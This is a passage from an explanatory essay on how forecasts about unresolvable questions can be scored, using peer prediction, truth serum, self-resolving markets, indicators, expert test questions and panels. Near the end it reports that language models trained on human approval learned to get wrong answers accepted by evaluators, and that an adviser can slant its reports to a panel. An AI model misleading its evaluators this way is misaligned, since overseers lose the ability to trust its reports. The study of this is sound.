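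In a June 2021 experiment, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, which could win prizes for matching the actual outcomes, for matching a group of superforecasters, or by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the superforecaster-matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. A second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, slightly favoured scoring against outcomes (p = 0.03).

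This study supports the idea that predicting good forecasters' answers can motivate people about as well as predicting events. Lehmann objects that the study did not test the full method, because participants predicted the answers of superforecasters instead of a group like their own. The participants may have treated the superforecasters' answers as almost the same as the truth.

Karger and colleagues had already used the full method in August 2020, when two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams could not communicate with each other, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Some later research supported their judgments, for instance that banning only large gatherings would do relatively little. But the teams ranked a three-week stay-at-home order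 as the best single policy, and several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Despite their agreement, the teams' combined median forecast of total COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, far below the actual number of about 379,000.

### Peer prediction

Rewarding people only for agreeing can make them hide what they know. Lehmann describes a game that rewards two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx has reason to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

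Paying people for agreeing with the next rater can reward lying. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed a payment that avoids this problem. In their example, half of all products are good. A good product pleases 85% of buyers and a bad one pleases 45%. If Diana dislikes hers, it is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of liking it. If her pay depended on agreeing with that buyer, she would do best to lie and say she liked it.

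Under peer prediction, a buyer named Diana reports only whether she liked the product, and the organiser uses her report to forecast whether the next buyer will report liking it. The forecast is 71% if Diana says she liked it and 54% if she says she did not. Diana gets the log score of that forecast, where lower is better. If she did not like the product, she expects a score of 0.69 if she tells the truth and 0.76 if she lies.

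Honesty is her best choice only if the next buyer is honest too. If all buyers always claim to be pleased, each scores 0.34, while honest buyers average 0.63. Miller and colleagues suggest that raters fund each other's payments, so that they cannot all gain by colluding. The organiser also needs to know the 85% and 45%. A shop can estimate them from thousands of earlier ratings, but a council asking about a new research direction has no such history.

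### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a method that does not require the organiser to know these figures. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. The score for an answer is

ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean and higher scores are better. Suppose a ministry asks 100 engineers whether most new cars in 2050 will have solid-state batteries.

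| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 40% | +0.47 |
| No | 75% | 60% | −0.22 |

"Yes" wins because it was more common than people had predicted, even though most of the engineers said no. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An engineer who believes in solid-state batteries therefore has reason to expect "yes" to be more common than her colleagues predict. A second part of the score rewards her for accurately predicting the share of engineers giving each answer. Prelec's proof assumes many respondents who all had the same beliefs before receiving their own information.

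The method does not show that "yes" is correct. Perhaps 40% of the engineers had read the same misleading article and the others didn't know how popular it was.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check and found the evidence for them limited and generally weak. Many of the methods are so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their pay, so the incentive is unlikely to work. Simpler methods have done better. Lehmann cites an experiment on unlikely events in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them with the Brier score.

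### Markets that settle themselves

A prediction market normally pays out when the event is decided. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecast in place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each one, the market closes with some fixed probability, such as 5%. If a forecaster changed the probability from q₀ to q, and the last forecast turns out to be r, the payment is

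r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

Suppose Erik moves the forecast from 50% to 70%. He earns 0.17 if the last forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. The last forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the person making it has seen everyone else's forecasts as well as her own evidence. The last few people get a flat fee, since someone forecasting just before the end could otherwise profit by misleading the last forecaster.

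Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is each forecaster's best strategy as long as the others are honest. They assume that the forecasters are rational and start from the same beliefs, and that each forecaster's private evidence is independent of the others' once the true answer is given. Ordinary prediction markets need similar assumptions to guarantee honesty, but unlike self-resolving markets, they eventually compare the forecasts with what happened.

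### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these methods of comparing forecasters have trouble with shared errors. Suppose two people estimate a quantity, and each estimate is the sum of the truth, an error they share and an error of their own. The difference between their estimates is

(truth + shared error + error 1) − (truth + shared error + error 2)
= error 1 − error 2.

When forecasters are scored on how well they predict each other, an error they all share doesn't lower their scores, however large it is. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters agreed that AI had only about a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. They would have earned excellent scores for predicting each other's forecasts.

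The problem is worse if the forecasters are copies of one AI model, because they have learned the same things and tend to make the same mistakes. By the formula for overlapping questions, ten copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much information as 1.1 independent forecasters. Models from different companies may also share many errors, because they learn from much of the same text.

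Copies would also violate the independence assumption behind self-resolving markets. Suppose an article favours an event by 3 to 1, which should move a forecast from 50% to 75%. If three copies read it and each treats the others' forecasts as separate evidence, they count the article three times, which raises the odds to 27 to 1 and the forecast to 96%.

Organisers can compare forecasters' mistakes on resolved questions to estimate how much their errors overlap, then choose forecasters who tend to make different mistakes. This helps only if the overlap is similar on questions that never resolve.

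### Early indicators

An early indicator is a short-term question whose answer should change a long-term forecast. Suppose George gives solid-state batteries a 30% chance of being in most new cars by 2040. He would raise this to 60% if carmakers sold 100,000 cars with such batteries in 2028, and lower it to 10% if they did not. He thinks there is a 40% chance that they will sell that many.

The indicator's value is how much George should expect its answer to improve his Brier score on the 2040 question. Without the answer, he expects 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With it, he expects

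0.4 × (0.6 × 0.4) + 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.15,

an improvement of 0.06. A shorter formula gives the same result:

value = P(yes) × P(no) × (forecast if yes − forecast if no)².

An indicator that would change a forecast a lot can still be worth very little if it is unlikely to occur. For example, an indicator that would raise George's forecast to 90% but has a 1% chance of occurring has a value of about 0.004.

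When the sales figures come out, evaluators can score George's 40% forecast like any other. It is harder to use the figures to judge his 30% forecast for 2040, because his conditional forecasts of 60% and 10% are opinions too. A rival might think that early sales reveal more about subsidies than about batteries. The outcome in 2040 will provide evidence about only one of the conditional forecasts, since the carmakers will either have reached the target or not.

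The link between indicator and outcome therefore needs its own track record. Researchers could check how often earlier car technologies with similar early sales went on to dominate the market. Even a strong link can fail when people start acting on the indicator. Doctors knew that patients with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial reported in 1989 that 7.7% of patients taking either of two such drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo.

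*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring to find good indicators, by rewarding forecasters for predicting which questions others will consider informative. This could speed up the search, but forecasters may all believe in an indicator that doesn't work.

### Test questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method in the 1980s and 1990s that scores experts on other questions with known answers. Before experts estimate an unknown quantity, such as the damage from a possible nuclear accident, they answer perhaps ten or twenty test questions from their field whose answers only the analysts know. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the expert sees a 5% chance that the answer is below the low value and a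 5% chance that it is above the high one.

A well-calibrated expert should have about two of 20 answers fall outside her ranges. An expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The table assumes that the misses are split equally between too high and too low, and that the other answers are split equally above and below the expert's middle values.

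| Answers outside the expert's ranges, out of 20 | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.006 |

Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the result as the expert's weight in a combined forecast. Experts with very low calibration scores usually get no weight. If two experts' ranges are equally informative, one with two misses gets about 170 times the weight of one with eight.

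Critics worry that such weights partly reflect luck on a few test questions. In 2008 Robert Clemen recalculated the weights with some test questions left out, then used those questions to check the combined forecasts. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. In a larger 2017 analysis, Abigail Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which is unlikely to be luck. But both were scored on the product of calibration and information, which Cooke's method also uses to choose its weights. The weighted forecasts were more informative than the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated, so someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might still prefer equal weights.

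The method also assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will do well on the real question. This is plausible when both concern the same kind of equipment or volcano, but much less plausible when the test covers recent measurements and the real question is about 2050. An AI system may have read the test answers during training, so analysts would need to test it on unpublished measurements.

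Sometimes evaluators can test people on the real questions instead. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still encourages honesty even if there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer. A funder could ask how likely each of ten studies is to replicate, then repeat one chosen at random and score only the forecast for that study.

### Verdicts by a panel

The battery council could name seven scientists now and have them vote in 2036 on whether it chose the right direction. The adviser could forecast the vote, and the forecast would resolve on a known date. It would measure how well the adviser predicts the panel's opinion, which is useful only if the panel is usually right. If a panel has a 20% chance of error in either direction, an adviser who is 90% sure of being right should forecast a favourable verdict with a probability of only

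0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74%.

Adding members to a group helps if they think independently. If five people each have a 70% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority will be right about 84% of the time. If they all rely on the same report, the figure could stay at 70%.

An adviser who earns money or influence from the panel's approval has a reason to recommend whatever the panel will like. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar problem with "yes-men", employees who have their own view of a plan but also know what the boss thinks. No score based on agreement with the boss can separate an employee's own view from their knowledge of the boss's, so employees will at least partly repeat the boss's opinion.

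The adviser can also change the panel's opinion. If the panel learns what happened mainly from the adviser's reports, the adviser can emphasise its successes and explain away its failures. AI systems can learn to do this without anyone intending it. In a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, training language models on human approval made evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers but did not make the models better at the tasks. The evaluators had only a few minutes per answer, so a panel with months to investigate might be harder to mislead.

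The council's decision could influence the panel even if the adviser stays silent. After ten years of funding, there will be many more solid-state experts than sodium-ion experts, and their careers will depend on solid-state batteries. Choosing the panel in 2026, with members from both fields, would reduce this bias. The council could also ask a critic to argue the other side, and let only a random half of the panel read the adviser's reports before voting. A large gap between the two halves' votes would show that the reports had influenced the panel, though possibly by providing good evidence.

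The table compares the methods by how long they take, how easily the forecaster can influence the result, and what connects a good score to the truth.

| Method | Delay | Independence from the forecaster | Link to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | None | Low: forecasters can make their own answers agree | Inconsistency proves an error, but consistent forecasts can all be wrong |
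| Reciprocal scoring | Days or weeks | High if the teams cannot communicate | Good if the other team is accurate and the errors are not shared |
| Peer prediction and truth serum | Days or weeks | Moderate: groups may collude | Reveals honest opinions in theory, with little evidence in practice |
| Self-resolving markets | Until the market closes | Moderate: later forecasters see earlier forecasts | Good if later forecasters add independent evidence |
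| Early indicators | Months or years | High if the forecaster cannot affect the indicator | Depends on how well the indicator predicts the outcome |
| Test questions | None once the questions are ready | High if the answers stay secret | Real answers, but to other questions |
| Panel verdicts | Usually years | Low if the panel relies on the adviser's account | Depends on the panel's judgment |
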